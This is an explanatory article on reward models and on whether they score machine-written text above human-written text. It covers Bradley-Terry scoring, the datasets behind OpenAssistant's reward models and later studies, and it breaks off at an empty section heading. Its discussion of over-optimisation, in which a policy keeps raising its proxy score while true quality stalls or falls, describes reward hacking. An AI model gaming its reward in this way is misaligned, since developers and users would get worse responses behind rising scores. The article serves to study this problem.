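# Reward model over-optimisation and the scoring of machine-written and human-written responses

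## What does a reward model's score mean?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number used as a stand-in for human preference. The higher the score, the more likely a person is to favour that response over another. Companies that build chatbots train their language models to produce high-scoring responses because people could not judge every response generated during training. The score is an imperfect measure of preference, and a language model trained against it for long enough can keep raising its score after its responses have stopped improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

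Reward models score responses written by people, such as volunteers or forum users, and responses written by language models. The average scores of the two kinds can differ even where their quality does not. Whether this difference causes over-optimisation depends on what a score measures, and so on how people build reward models.

### The three steps of training

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, while RLHF covers style and other preferences that are hard to write as rules.

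*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later projects follow. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement for InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3.

The work began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote model answers, known as demonstrations, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

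For the next stage, reward modelling, the language model generated several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of four responses yields 6 preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). To make the reward model, the team removed the fine-tuned language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, and had the network output a single number instead.

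In the last step, policy training, the language model being trained (the policy) answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

The human judgements used to train reward models are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' judgements predicted the other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy.

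The responses in InstructGPT's pairs were all machine-written. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, describes training a model to summarise Reddit posts. The comparisons included summaries by the people who wrote the posts, so some pairs had one human-written and one machine-written response. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) sets out the same three stages and introduces OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that released its conversations and models openly.

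### From comparisons to scores

Contractors supply only an ordering, so something has to turn "this one is better" into a number. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and had its early use in ranking sports teams. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

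P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In a reward model the "competitors" are two responses to the same prompt.

Suppose one response scores 2.4 and another scores 1.4. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a judge prefers the first response. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would give the same probability.

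To train the network, developers minimise the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong.

| r(chosen) − r(rejected) | Predicted chance that the judge prefers the chosen response | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
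| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, 73% is the share of annotators who would choose the higher-scoring response, and the amount of disagreement among annotators sets the unit of the score. A difference of 3 means that about 95 annotators in 100 would pick the same response, which could be because the other response has a grave fault or a slight one that is obvious to everyone.

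Sun and colleagues also point out that a response in reward-model training usually appears in only one comparison. By contrast, in a public arena that ranks chatbots with the same formula, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. One comparison is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to infer scores from features of the text that responses share. Any feature that correlates with winning in the training pairs can raise the score, including features that mark who or what wrote the text.

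### Why the score has no zero

Take one prompt and add the same constant c to the score of every response to it. The loss depends on

(r(chosen) + c) − (r(rejected) + c) = r(chosen) − r(rejected),

so nothing changes. Both members of a pair answer the same prompt, which means that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt: plus 5 for a question about tax, minus 40 for a request for a poem. The training data cannot distinguish the reward model with these shifts from the one without them.

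In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences and, under the standard training objective, the same best policy.

A score of 3.2 means nothing until someone chooses a zero, and teams have chosen different ones. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written reference summaries. On either scale, a positive score means that a response scored above the average for human-written text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the zero at the policy's average score before optimisation, so a positive score there means only that the policy's score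 has risen.

Reward model scores have no fixed zero, so if human-written and machine-written responses answer different sets of prompts, a gap between their average scores may reflect the prompts alone. Comparing human-written and machine-written responses that answer the same prompt avoids this problem.

In practice, the constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt can carry some information about response quality, even though the algebra allows it to be arbitrary. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and used each of six open reward models to select the 30% with the highest scores. Human annotators had rated every response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selections by raw score averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 expected from random selection. The paper then subtracted from each score the average score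 of other responses to the same prompt. This removed the constant without changing the order of responses within any prompt, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

Three of the six were trained only on pairwise preferences, so the information can be present even when the loss doesn't train for it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without the term ordered pairs slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected worse responses from the pool, by about 0.12 points. Scores for different prompts are weak evidence about relative quality, and high accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee even that.

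### Optimising against a score

Once a reward model exists, its score becomes a target for optimisation. Gao and colleagues supplied the terms "proxy reward" for the score being optimised and "gold reward" for whatever an experiment treats as true quality. Human judgement is the natural choice for the gold reward, but collecting enough of it is expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and trained smaller ones to imitate it.

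Experimenters also need to know how far the policy has moved. The common measure is the KL divergence from the starting model:

KL = average of log(π(response) / π₀(response)),

where π is the probability under the policy, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and the average runs over responses that the policy generates. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy identical to the starting model has a KL divergence of 0. At 1 nat, the policy gives its own typical response roughly 2.7 times the probability that the starting model gave it.

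Most RLHF training maximises the policy's average score minus a penalty, which is β times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The developer sets β. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps it near the sort of text on which the reward model trained. Rafailov and colleagues use the exact solution to this objective, in which each response's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is its score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.5, one extra point of score makes a response about seven times as probable relative to its rivals. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the solution, because the rescaling cancels it.

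A developer can also optimise against a reward model without training the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The language model's weights don't change, but the selected responses are no longer typical of it, so best-of-n has a KL divergence too. Gao and colleagues compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives this expression as an upper bound, citing a later proof. The divergence grows slowly with n: it is 0.6 nats for the best of 4, about 6 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried.

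Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops rising or begins to fall. The proxy reward keeps rising, so the training record alone does not show the problem.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which quality first stalls and then worsens. Wahi's stricter test requires independently measured quality to fall while the proxy rises. Either way, the failure differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is a faulty measure of quality.

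### Two meanings of "synthetic"

The literature uses "synthetic" to describe both text written by a machine and comparisons judged by one, and the difference matters here. Kilcher and colleagues use it for the 8,576 machine-written messages among the 161,443 in the OpenAssistant data. Gao and colleagues use it for 100,000 comparisons in which a reward model decided which response was better.

Either people or machines can write the responses in a reward model's training pairs, and either can label them. InstructGPT's pairs had machine-written responses and human labels. Gao and colleagues used mach
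-written responses and machine labels in their experiments. A developer could also ask a language model to choose between two answers that people wrote on a forum. Developers have a financial reason to use synthetic labels. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, while a judgement by a strong language model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while synthetic labels are biased with little noise. Calling training data "synthetic" doesn't specify whether machines supplied the responses, the labels or both. If a reward model favours machine-written responses, the cause might be the responses in its training pairs or the labels on them.

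### A fixed offset and over-optimisation

A score offset is a difference in average score between two sources of text that a difference in quality does not explain. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly except that it adds 2 points to every machine-written response. Given a machine-written and a human-written response of equal quality, it would predict an 88% chance that a judge prefers the machine-written one, when the correct figure is 50%. The 2 points do not cancel because they are added to only one of the two scores.

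A 2-point bonus for machine-written responses does no harm when the reward model is used as a training target. The policy's outputs are all machine-written, so they all receive the bonus. It therefore changes neither the response that best-of-n picks nor the policy that maximises score under a KL penalty. Wahi notes more generally that a proxy equal to true reward plus a constant ranks outputs exactly as true reward does, so selecting from more samples cannot cause a systematic decline in true reward. The gap between proxy and gold reward stays at 2 points throughout training. Wahi suggests reporting how much the gap has grown from the starting model, because its raw size depends on the choice of zero point.

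The imaginary reward model's 2-point offset could also go unnoticed. If the training data had contained no mixed pairs, the 2 points would have cancelled in every comparison, so the loss would have been the same with or without them.

The extra points can cause problems if they are uneven. Suppose they come from a feature that is more common in machine-written text, such as length or a stock opening phrase. The average difference between human-written and machine-written responses could still be exactly 2 points, but some of the policy's responses would get more of the bonus than others, and training could push the policy towards those responses even if their quality is lower. Even and uneven bonuses can produce the same average difference, so measuring it is not enough to determine whether optimisation will go wrong.

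## Whose writing were OpenAssistant's and later open reward models trained on?

Whether a score offset could go unnoticed in training a real reward model depends on who wrote the two responses in each training pair.

OpenAssistant released two families of reward models in the first half of 2023. The earlier family builds on DeBERTa, a Microsoft model of about 0.4 billion parameters that classifies text rather than generating it. The later family builds on Pythia, a series of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, and has versions with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. OpenAssistant trained the two families on seven datasets in total.

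| Dataset | Used for | Who wrote the chosen response | Who wrote the rejected response | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT comparisons | both families | language model | language model | people |
| Summaries from feedback | both families | language model or Reddit user | language model or Reddit user | people |
| synthetic-instruct-gptj-pairwise | DeBERTa | language model | language model, apparently GPT-J | probably nobody |
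| HH-RLHF | DeBERTa version 2, Pythia | language model | language model | people |
| OASST1 | Pythia | volunteer, with possible exceptions | volunteer, with possible exceptions | other volunteers |
| SHP | Pythia | Reddit user | Reddit user | Reddit voters |
| HellaSwag | Pythia | person | language model | nobody: the real ending counts as correct |

### The DeBERTa models

The first version of OpenAssistant's reward model was trained on WebGPT comparisons, summaries and synthetic pairs. The WebGPT comparisons come from a project in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to browse the web and answer long questions with references (*WebGPT*). According to GitHub's *awesome llm human preference datasets*, the dataset contains about 20,000 comparisons, each between two model answers that people had rated. The summaries come from Stiennon and colleagues, and some were written by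 people.

Version 2 added HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 comparisons for training a helpful and harmless assistant. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and picked the better of two replies, so both replies in each pair are machine-written.

OpenAssistant's model cards, or short public descriptions, for the first two versions of its reward model are both titled *Reward model trained from human feedback*. The version 2 card gives the accuracy of both versions on pairs held back from training.

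| Held-back pairs | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT comparisons | 61.13% | 61.57% |
| Summaries from feedback | 72.23% | 71.47% |
| Synthetic pairs | 99.94% | 99.88% |
| HH-RLHF | 55.62% | 69.25% |

Random guessing would score 50%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They judged different material, but their agreement rate suggests that 69% or 71% may be close to the limit set by noisy human labels. Version 1 was not trained on HH-RLHF and did little better than guessing on it, so what it had learned from web answers, summaries and synthetic pairs barely carried over to Anthropic's conversations.

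The synthetic result is too good to reflect judgements of quality. OpenAssistant warned on both cards that some surface pattern probably reveals the better answer. The version 2 card's comparison of five networks, one of them several times the size of the released model, supports this. All five scored between 99.77% and 99.94% on the synthetic pairs, but none reached 62% on WebGPT. If the synthetic pairs had required judging quality, the weaker networks should have made more mistakes.

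The dataset's name refers to GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, which apparently wrote the rejected answers while a stronger model wrote the chosen ones. If so, nobody needed to compare the answers, because the label records which model wrote each one. A reward model trained on these pairs could identify the rejected answer by any pattern typical of GPT-J, such as repetition or breaking off mid-sentence, and it learns to subtract points for that pattern wherever it occurs. The effect on scores for human-written text is hard to predict, since a forum answer might share some patterns with GPT-J's answers and others with the stronger model's.

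The only human-written responses in the DeBERTa mixture are Reddit summaries, usually a sentence or two long. DeBERTa had been pretrained on human-written text before OpenAssistant adapted it, but it was never trained to score a person's answer to a question. On the version 2 card, OpenAssistant describes the task as predicting which "generated answer" people would judge better. It recommends the model for evaluating question-answering systems, for RLHF and for detecting toxic replies, but does not list comparing human-written responses with machine-written ones as a use.

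### The Pythia models

By the spring of 2023 OpenAssistant had its own volunteers' data. The commit history of OpenAssistant's *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023) dates the upload of the smaller Pythia reward model to April 11. OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* gives the mixture for the larger one:

- OASST1, the volunteers' conversations, in English, Spanish, German and French
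- SHP, apart from pairs kept for validation
- WebGPT comparisons, with 5% kept for validation
- half of HellaSwag
- a tenth of HH-RLHF
- a tenth of the summaries

The synthetic pairs that had been so easy for DeBERTa are missing from this list.

SHP changes the balance of authorship. Each of its pairs consists of two Reddit comments on the same post. A comment counts as preferred if it collected more votes than another comment even though it went up later, when it had less time to gather them. DagsHub hosts a copy of the dataset's card, which gives 385,000 such preferences in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. By comparison, a tenth of HH-RLHF is about 17,000 pairs, and 95% of WebGPT is about 19,000. Unless OpenAssistant's training code thinned SHP out, people had written both responses in most of the pairs that the 6.9B model saw. (The later SHP-2, according to HackMD's *SHP-2*,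 has 4.8 million preferences and adds answers from the question-and-answer network StackExchange.)

HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, is an odd choice, and a Hugging Face user, reign12, asked in *More details on training data for reward model* how it could serve as a comparison dataset. A language model is given the start of a short passage, such as a video caption or a step in a how-to article, and has to pick the true continuation from four options. A person wrote the true ending and a language model wrote the other three. The test's creators kept wrong endings that other models were poor at rejecting. To turn an item into preference pairs, a developer marks the true ending as chosen and a false one as rejected.

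HellaSwag therefore supplies many pairs of one human-written and one machine-written response, in which the human-written one is always labelled as better. Training on these pairs pushes a reward model to score machine-written text lower. It is uncertain how far this carries over to chatbot replies, because the false endings are short, often make no sense, and come from a generator several years older than ChatGPT.

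The 6.9B reward model was also trained on a good deal of machine-written text before it was trained on any preference pairs. OpenAssistant built it on a version of Pythia whose name includes "gpt4all-pretrain". For the 1.4B version of that base, OpenAssistant lists a training mix that includes jokes, recipes, school mathematics and two collections of answers from OpenAI's models, GPT4All and Alpaca. At that stage the network was trained to predict the answers rather than rank them, but it could still have learned to treat their style as normal for an assistant.

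### How the volunteers wrote and ranked

OASST1 covers 35 languages and contains 91,829 messages to the assistant and 69,614 assistant replies. People submitted 152,867 of these messages, and the other 8,576 are synthetic. The messages form trees, in which a first message gets several replies, each reply can get several follow-ups, and so on. More than 13,500 volunteers took part, though a small number of them wrote a large share of the text. A second release, described on Hugging Face, has 208,584 messages and runs to November 2023.

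In OASST1, volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. Under the guidelines, assistant replies had to be polite, use verified facts, and be formatted with paragraphs and markup for lists, tables and code. On medical, legal and other risky questions, the reply also had to mention that the assistant was a language model and could be wrong. Human-written responses therefore vary a lot between datasets, since OASST1's volunteers were imitating a chatbot, while the people in SHP were writing as themselves for other Reddit users.

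Some of the volunteers' text may not be their own. The guidelines forbade pasting from ChatGPT, and the organisers banned people they caught doing it. They also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues concede that these checks cannot have removed all the pasted text, so 152,867 is an upper limit on the number of messages that people wrote themselves.

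Other volunteers then ranked the replies to each message. The guidelines put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and told rankers to ignore length, although the page for writing replies had a progress bar to encourage longer ones. Under the settings Kilcher and colleagues report, a message needed three rankings.

The project merged rankings that disagreed using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method published by Nicolaus Tideman in 1987. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. The method compares the replies two at a time and counts how many volunteers prefer each. A and B each beat C by three votes to none, and A beats B by two votes to one. The method adds these results to a combined order, starting with the clearest, and skips any that would create a circle, such as C above A when A is already above B and B above C. Here it skips nothing,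 and the final order is A, B, C. Each merged ranking then supplied training pairs, as in InstructGPT.

Merging the votes removes some of the noise, but also the record of how much there was. A reply that won two votes to one and a reply that won three to none are both labelled "chosen", and the Bradley-Terry loss treats the two pairs identically.

### Did OASST1 contain mixed pairs?

OASST1 would hold the best available evidence on how people compare machine-written and human-written replies if its volunteers ranked the two together, but the published record is contradictory on whether they did. Kilcher and colleagues write that, unlike InstructGPT's reward models, theirs were trained on rankings of human-written messages. They suspect this partly explains why reinforcement learning improved their language models less consistently than OpenAI's, and they planned to collect rankings of their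 own models' replies.

But the training file named on the 6.9B model's card is called "2023-03-27_oasst_research_ready_synth", and the "synth" suggests that it included synthetic messages. Another user, LetsJumP, asked where to find this file in *Where is the input file of augment_oasst ?*. For training reward models, OpenAssistant recommends a different release, dated April 12, which has 88,838 messages from finished trees. In a copy of the table of finished conversations on Hugging Face, the "synthetic" column has only one value, and every visible row reads "false", so training on that version provides no pairs with a reply labelled as machine-written.

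OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked at least some machine-written replies, if the sample message on the OpenAssistant dataset card is real. The sample is the opening of a story written by one of the project's own models. It is marked as synthetic and has rank 0, which means first place. Even if all 8,576 synthetic messages were assistant replies and all were in the training file, they would make up only about 12% of the 69,614 replies. The Pythia models were most likely trained on either no mixed pairs from OASST1 or a modest number.

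### What missing mixed pairs imply

Take any trained reward model r and change it as follows. Let m be 1 for a machine-written response and 0 for a human-written one, and add a constant c to every machine-written score:

r′(response) = r(response) + c · m(response).

The loss for a pair depends only on the difference between the two scores, which becomes

r′(chosen) − r′(rejected) = r(chosen) − r(rejected) + c · (m(chosen) − m(rejected)).

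The last bracket is 1 − 1 = 0 if both responses are machine-written and 0 − 0 = 0 if both are human-written, so the loss is the same for every value of c. A dataset without mixed pairs therefore contains no information about c, however large it is and however careful its judges were. Adding SHP to HH-RLHF doesn't help, because the combined data contains both kinds of text but never in the same comparison.

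In a mixed pair the bracket is +1 if the machine-written response won and −1 if it lost. Suppose that a reward model, before the constant is added, gives both sides of every mixed pair the same score, and that the machine-written side wins a share p of the time. The average loss on these pairs is

−p · log σ(c) − (1 − p) · log σ(−c),

which is smallest where σ(c) = p, or c = log(p / (1 − p)). If the machine-written side wins half the time, c is 0. If it wins 60% of the time, c is about 0.4, and at 88% it is about 2.

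Estimating the single constant c doesn't take many such pairs. Its standard error is roughly 1 / √(N · p · (1 − p)), where N is the number of mixed pairs. With 400 evenly split pairs it is 0.1 points, which is small next to the 2-point offset in the earlier example. However, c is fitted to the judges' preferences. If they chose purely on quality, c reflects a real difference in quality and there is no score offset, but if they also liked the manner of one source, c includes that liking.

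HellaSwag is the extreme case, with p = 0. The loss there keeps falling as c decreases, so no finite value of c minimises it, but the gain soon becomes tiny because the average loss is already about 0.05 at c = −3. A real network can also distinguish true endings from false ones by their meaning, which reduces the pressure to use authorship as a shortcut.

In a real network, c may differ between tasks. The DeBERTa models had mixed pairs only among Reddit summaries, so the data could determine c for summaries without determining it for answers to questions. The network will still apply some value of c to answers, but nothing in its training checks that value.

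The other is that c need not be zero when the data leave it undetermined. A network has no separate input for authorship and scores features such as length, layout and tone. Suppose judges comparing machine-written answers value each extra 100 words at half a point. The reward model will apply the same rate to human-written answers. If these are on average 200 words shorter, they will score a full point lower, although no judge compared the two kinds. This gap may or may not be deserved, and the training loss would be just as low for a reward model that removed it by adding one point to every human-written answer.

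Regularisation can also unintentionally affect how the average scores of two sources compare. Kilcher and colleagues mention an optional term in their loss that keeps scores from drifting too far. If such a term penalises the square of each score, the penalty for a pair whose scores differ by 2 points is smallest when the chosen response scores +1 and the rejected one −1. Pairs of forum comments and pairs of chatbot replies would then both centre on zero. This would pull the two sources' average scores together even if one source were much better, and a reader could mistake equal averages for evidence of equal quality.

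### Who writes and who judges in later datasets

The larger changes after OpenAssistant were in who judged the responses. *Ultrafeedback* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of the same name with 63,000 preference pairs, whose responses were sampled from language models other than the one being trained and rated by GPT-4. Machines supplied both the text and the labels, whereas WebGPT and HH-RLHF used human judges for machine-written text.

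Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of open reward models from 2025, takes this to a much larger scale. Its developers gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People checked a small part of the labels, and language models used those to sort and relabel the rest. At a dollar or more per human judgement, labelling all 26 million pairs would have cost at least 26 million dollars.

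NVIDIA kept human judges for HelpSteer2, partly for legal reasons. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note that several model providers' terms forbid using model outputs to develop competing models, which makes datasets built with GPT-4 risky for companies. They generated most responses with NVIDIA's own models and 7.9% with Mixtral, an open model. Contractors for the data company Scale AI wrote the remaining 5.9%.

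About 1,260 of the dataset's 21,362 responses (5.9%) are human-written. The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources, so each of these is paired with a machine-written one, and roughly 12% of the 10,681 pairs are mixed. By the formula above, 1,260 evenly split pairs would be enough to estimate a single constant to within about 0.06 points.

Wang and colleagues trained their reward model to predict ratings instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the loss was the squared difference between prediction and rating. Adding 2 points to all machine-written responses would make nearly every prediction for them worse, so the ratings would determine the constant even without pairs that compare a machine-written response with a human-written one. Ratings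 also fix the zero, since a predicted helpfulness of 3 means the same thing for every prompt. The annotators' biases remain, as they do with pairs. If annotators give tidy formatting higher ratings, the reward model will learn to predict those higher ratings.

Scores on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of chosen and rejected responses, give some idea of how much the training data matter. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, on different datasets. It scored 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, 79.1% on OpenAssistant's data and 88.8% on HelpSteer2. A Pythia reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on OpenAssistant's data, scored 70.0% overall but only 48.7% on the hard chat questions, where guessing gives 50%. With OpenAssistant's data, the 70-billion-parameter model thus scored about 9 points higher than the 1.4-billion-parameter one,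 and replacing those data with HelpSteer2 added about 10 more. The datasets differ in more than authorship, since HelpSteer2 also has responses from newer models, more careful annotation and the five separate ratings.

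## Do reward models score machine-written text above human-written text?

A reward model trained without pairs that compare human-written text with machine-written text will still tend to give the two kinds different average scores, although nothing in its training determines how large the difference should be. When researchers score both kinds, some reward models give machine-written text higher scores and others give it lower ones. Changing the training pairs can reverse which kind the same network scores higher.

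### Stories, news and medical answers

The most direct evidence about OpenAssistant's reward model comes from *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024), a paper on detecting machine-written text. Lee, Tack and Shin used the unmodified version 2 of the DeBERTa reward model to score passages written by people and passages that language models wrote on the same subjects.

They report the result as AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. For example, if three human-written texts score 1, 2 and 4, and three machine-written texts score 3, 5 and 6, the machine-written text scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairings, so AUROC is 89%. At 50%, neither kind tends to score higher, and below 50%, human-written text does. AUROC depends only on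 the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter where a reward model's zero lies.

The reward model's AUROC was 92.8% for distinguishing stories by Reddit users from stories by GPT-4. DetectGPT, a method designed to detect machine-written text, reached 80.9% on the same stories. The reward model's average AUROC across stories, news and biomedical answers was 79.0%, which implies an average of about 72% for news and biomedical answers. If the scores for human-written and machine-written text followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would be about 2.1 standard deviations apart at an AUROC of 92.8% and about 0.8 apart at 72%.

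The two groups of scores overlap a good deal. Lee and colleagues also set a threshold that 1% of human-written texts exceeded, and only 16.7% of GPT-4's texts scored above it. That figure is unreliable because each kind of text had only 150 human-written examples, so one or two unusually high scores determine the threshold.

The biomedical answers deserve more weight than the other test sets because they are the only question-and-answer material, and so the closest to a chatbot's replies. The model's scores separated human-written text from text by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus less clearly on these answers than on essays or stories. OpenAssistant trained the model mainly to score answers to questions, and a large gap on short stories may not carry over to answers.

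Lee and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in three other open reward models, two built on Google's Gemma and one on Meta's Llama 3. They tested these models only on stories and showed the scores as histograms. The larger Gemma model separated machine-written from human-written text better than the smaller one.

AUROC compares human-written stories with machine-written stories on other subjects, so it is affected by the constant that a reward model adds to every score for a given prompt. These constants don't favour either group, because both cover the same subjects, but they spread the scores out and pull AUROC towards 50%. Comparing texts on the same subject might show a clearer separation.

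A bigger problem is that nobody rated the texts. GPT-4 may simply write better stories than the average Reddit user, in which case some of the gap reflects a real difference in quality. Some of the human-written texts may also be incomplete. Lee and colleagues print two examples, a story and a news report, that stop in mid-sentence, while GPT-4 Turbo's story comes to an end. The two examples may have been shortened only for printing, but if the reward model scored the shortened versions, part of the gap is a penalty for unfinished text.

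The paper's headline result, an AUROC of 97.9% on GPT-4's texts, comes from a version of OpenAssistant's reward model that Lee and colleagues trained further to make it a better detector. They used questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered, and always marked ChatGPT's answer as preferred. They also added answers that Llama 3 had half reworded, and ranked these between the other two. The tuned model detected 77.0% of GPT-4's texts at the 1% threshold. It gave one human-written story a score of −6.01 and GPT-4 Turbo's story on the same subject 4.91. This gap of about 11 points doesn't measure the original OpenAssistant model's offset, because the extra training was meant to widen the gap.

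### Forum answers

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, found the opposite in a reward model trained only on answers that people had written. The team, at Microsoft Research, collected 905,000 questions from Stack Exchange, with an average of 3.4 answers each, and trained a network of 220 million parameters to give higher scores to answers with more upvotes. The loss for a pair was

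loss = max(0, λ − [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]),

where λ is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes. An answer with ten times as many votes as another had to score at least 1 point higher, and an answer with twice as many had to score 0.3 higher. Beyond that the loss was zero. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, it depends only on differences.

The trained network gave ChatGPT's answers low scores, but human annotators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the most upvoted human answer by 57% to 43%. That is a lead of log(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28 points, on the Bradley-Terry scale. By the annotators' standard, the network therefore scored the machine-written answers too low. Lee and colleagues had no such annotator preferences for their stories.

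Rosset and colleagues then added other kinds of pairs to the training data, one kind at a time. They dropped any kind for which annotators chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time. As one test, they had a language model merge the two most upvoted answers to a question, and recorded how often the network scored the merged answer above each of the originals.

| Pairs added to the training data | Author of chosen / rejected answer | Merged answer scores above top answer | Merged answer scores above second answer |
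| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (upvotes only) | person / person | 25.7% | 34.9% |
| An answer to the question over an answer to a related question | person / person | 47.0% | 57.7% |
| ChatGPT with search results over ChatGPT without | machine / machine | 66.3% | 80.3% |
| ChatGPT's answer over a copy with corrupted facts | machine / machine | 58.2% | 73.8% |
| An answer from relevant sources over one from irrelevant sources | machine / machine | 59.7% | 75.8% |
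| A merged answer over a less upvoted forum answer | machine / person | 97.4% | 98.6% |

Each row keeps the pairs from the rows above it. The network and the number of training steps stayed the same, so the changes come from the data.

By the third row, the merged answer's success rate against the top answer had risen by 40 percentage points without any mixed pairs. Data without mixed pairs don't determine the constant for machine-written text, but adding new pairs can still shift it. Two ChatGPT answers are similar in style, so to tell them apart the network has to score something else, such as the use of evidence, which is also a feature of forum answers. This is probably how pairs of machine-written answers helped to put both kinds of text on one scale. Rosset and colleagues judged from the score distributions that the first three rows' data were the minimum needed to place ChatGPT's answers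 near the best human ones.

The pairs in the last row are mixed, and the machine-written answer always wins, the reverse of HellaSwag. Those pairs pushed the merged answers' success rate close to 100%. A merged answer may well be better than the answers it was made from, but it is doubtful that it beats the forum's favourite 97 times in 100. A larger, 7-billion-parameter network reached 99.0%. Rosset and colleagues then had GPT-4 grade the answers in the machine-written pairs and used the grades to set λ for each pair, after which the larger network's rate fell to 59.0%. They concluded that a reward model can overfit to the length and style of machine-written answers even when it has trained on both kinds.

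They also tested OpenAssistant's 6.9B reward model. It matched people's choices 76.5% of the time on the WebGPT comparisons, which were part of its training data and contain only machine-written answers. It did much worse at ranking human-written forum answers. For each Stack Exchange question, it ranked the question's own answers, 3.6 on average, together with about 40 answers to related questions. Its score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the most upvoted answer, averaged over questions and multiplied by 100. A reward model that always ranked that answer fourth would score 25.

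| Ranking method | Stack Exchange | Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest answer first | 15.0 | 6.2 |
| OpenAssistant 6.9B | 25.0 | 12.7 |
| Upvotes only | 31.2 | 11.1 |
| Upvotes plus answers to related questions | 64.3 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4, shown all the answers at once | 45.5 | 39.6 |

With this many candidates, a random order would score about 10 on Stack Exchange and 9 on Reddit. OpenAssistant's model was only slightly better than chance on Reddit questions, even though its training data included many Reddit comments. People wrote every candidate, so this result isn't evidence that the model penalises human-written text. The model was poor at noticing when an answer belonged to another question. Training on SHP would do little to correct this, because both comments in each pair reply to the same post.

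### Prize-winning authors
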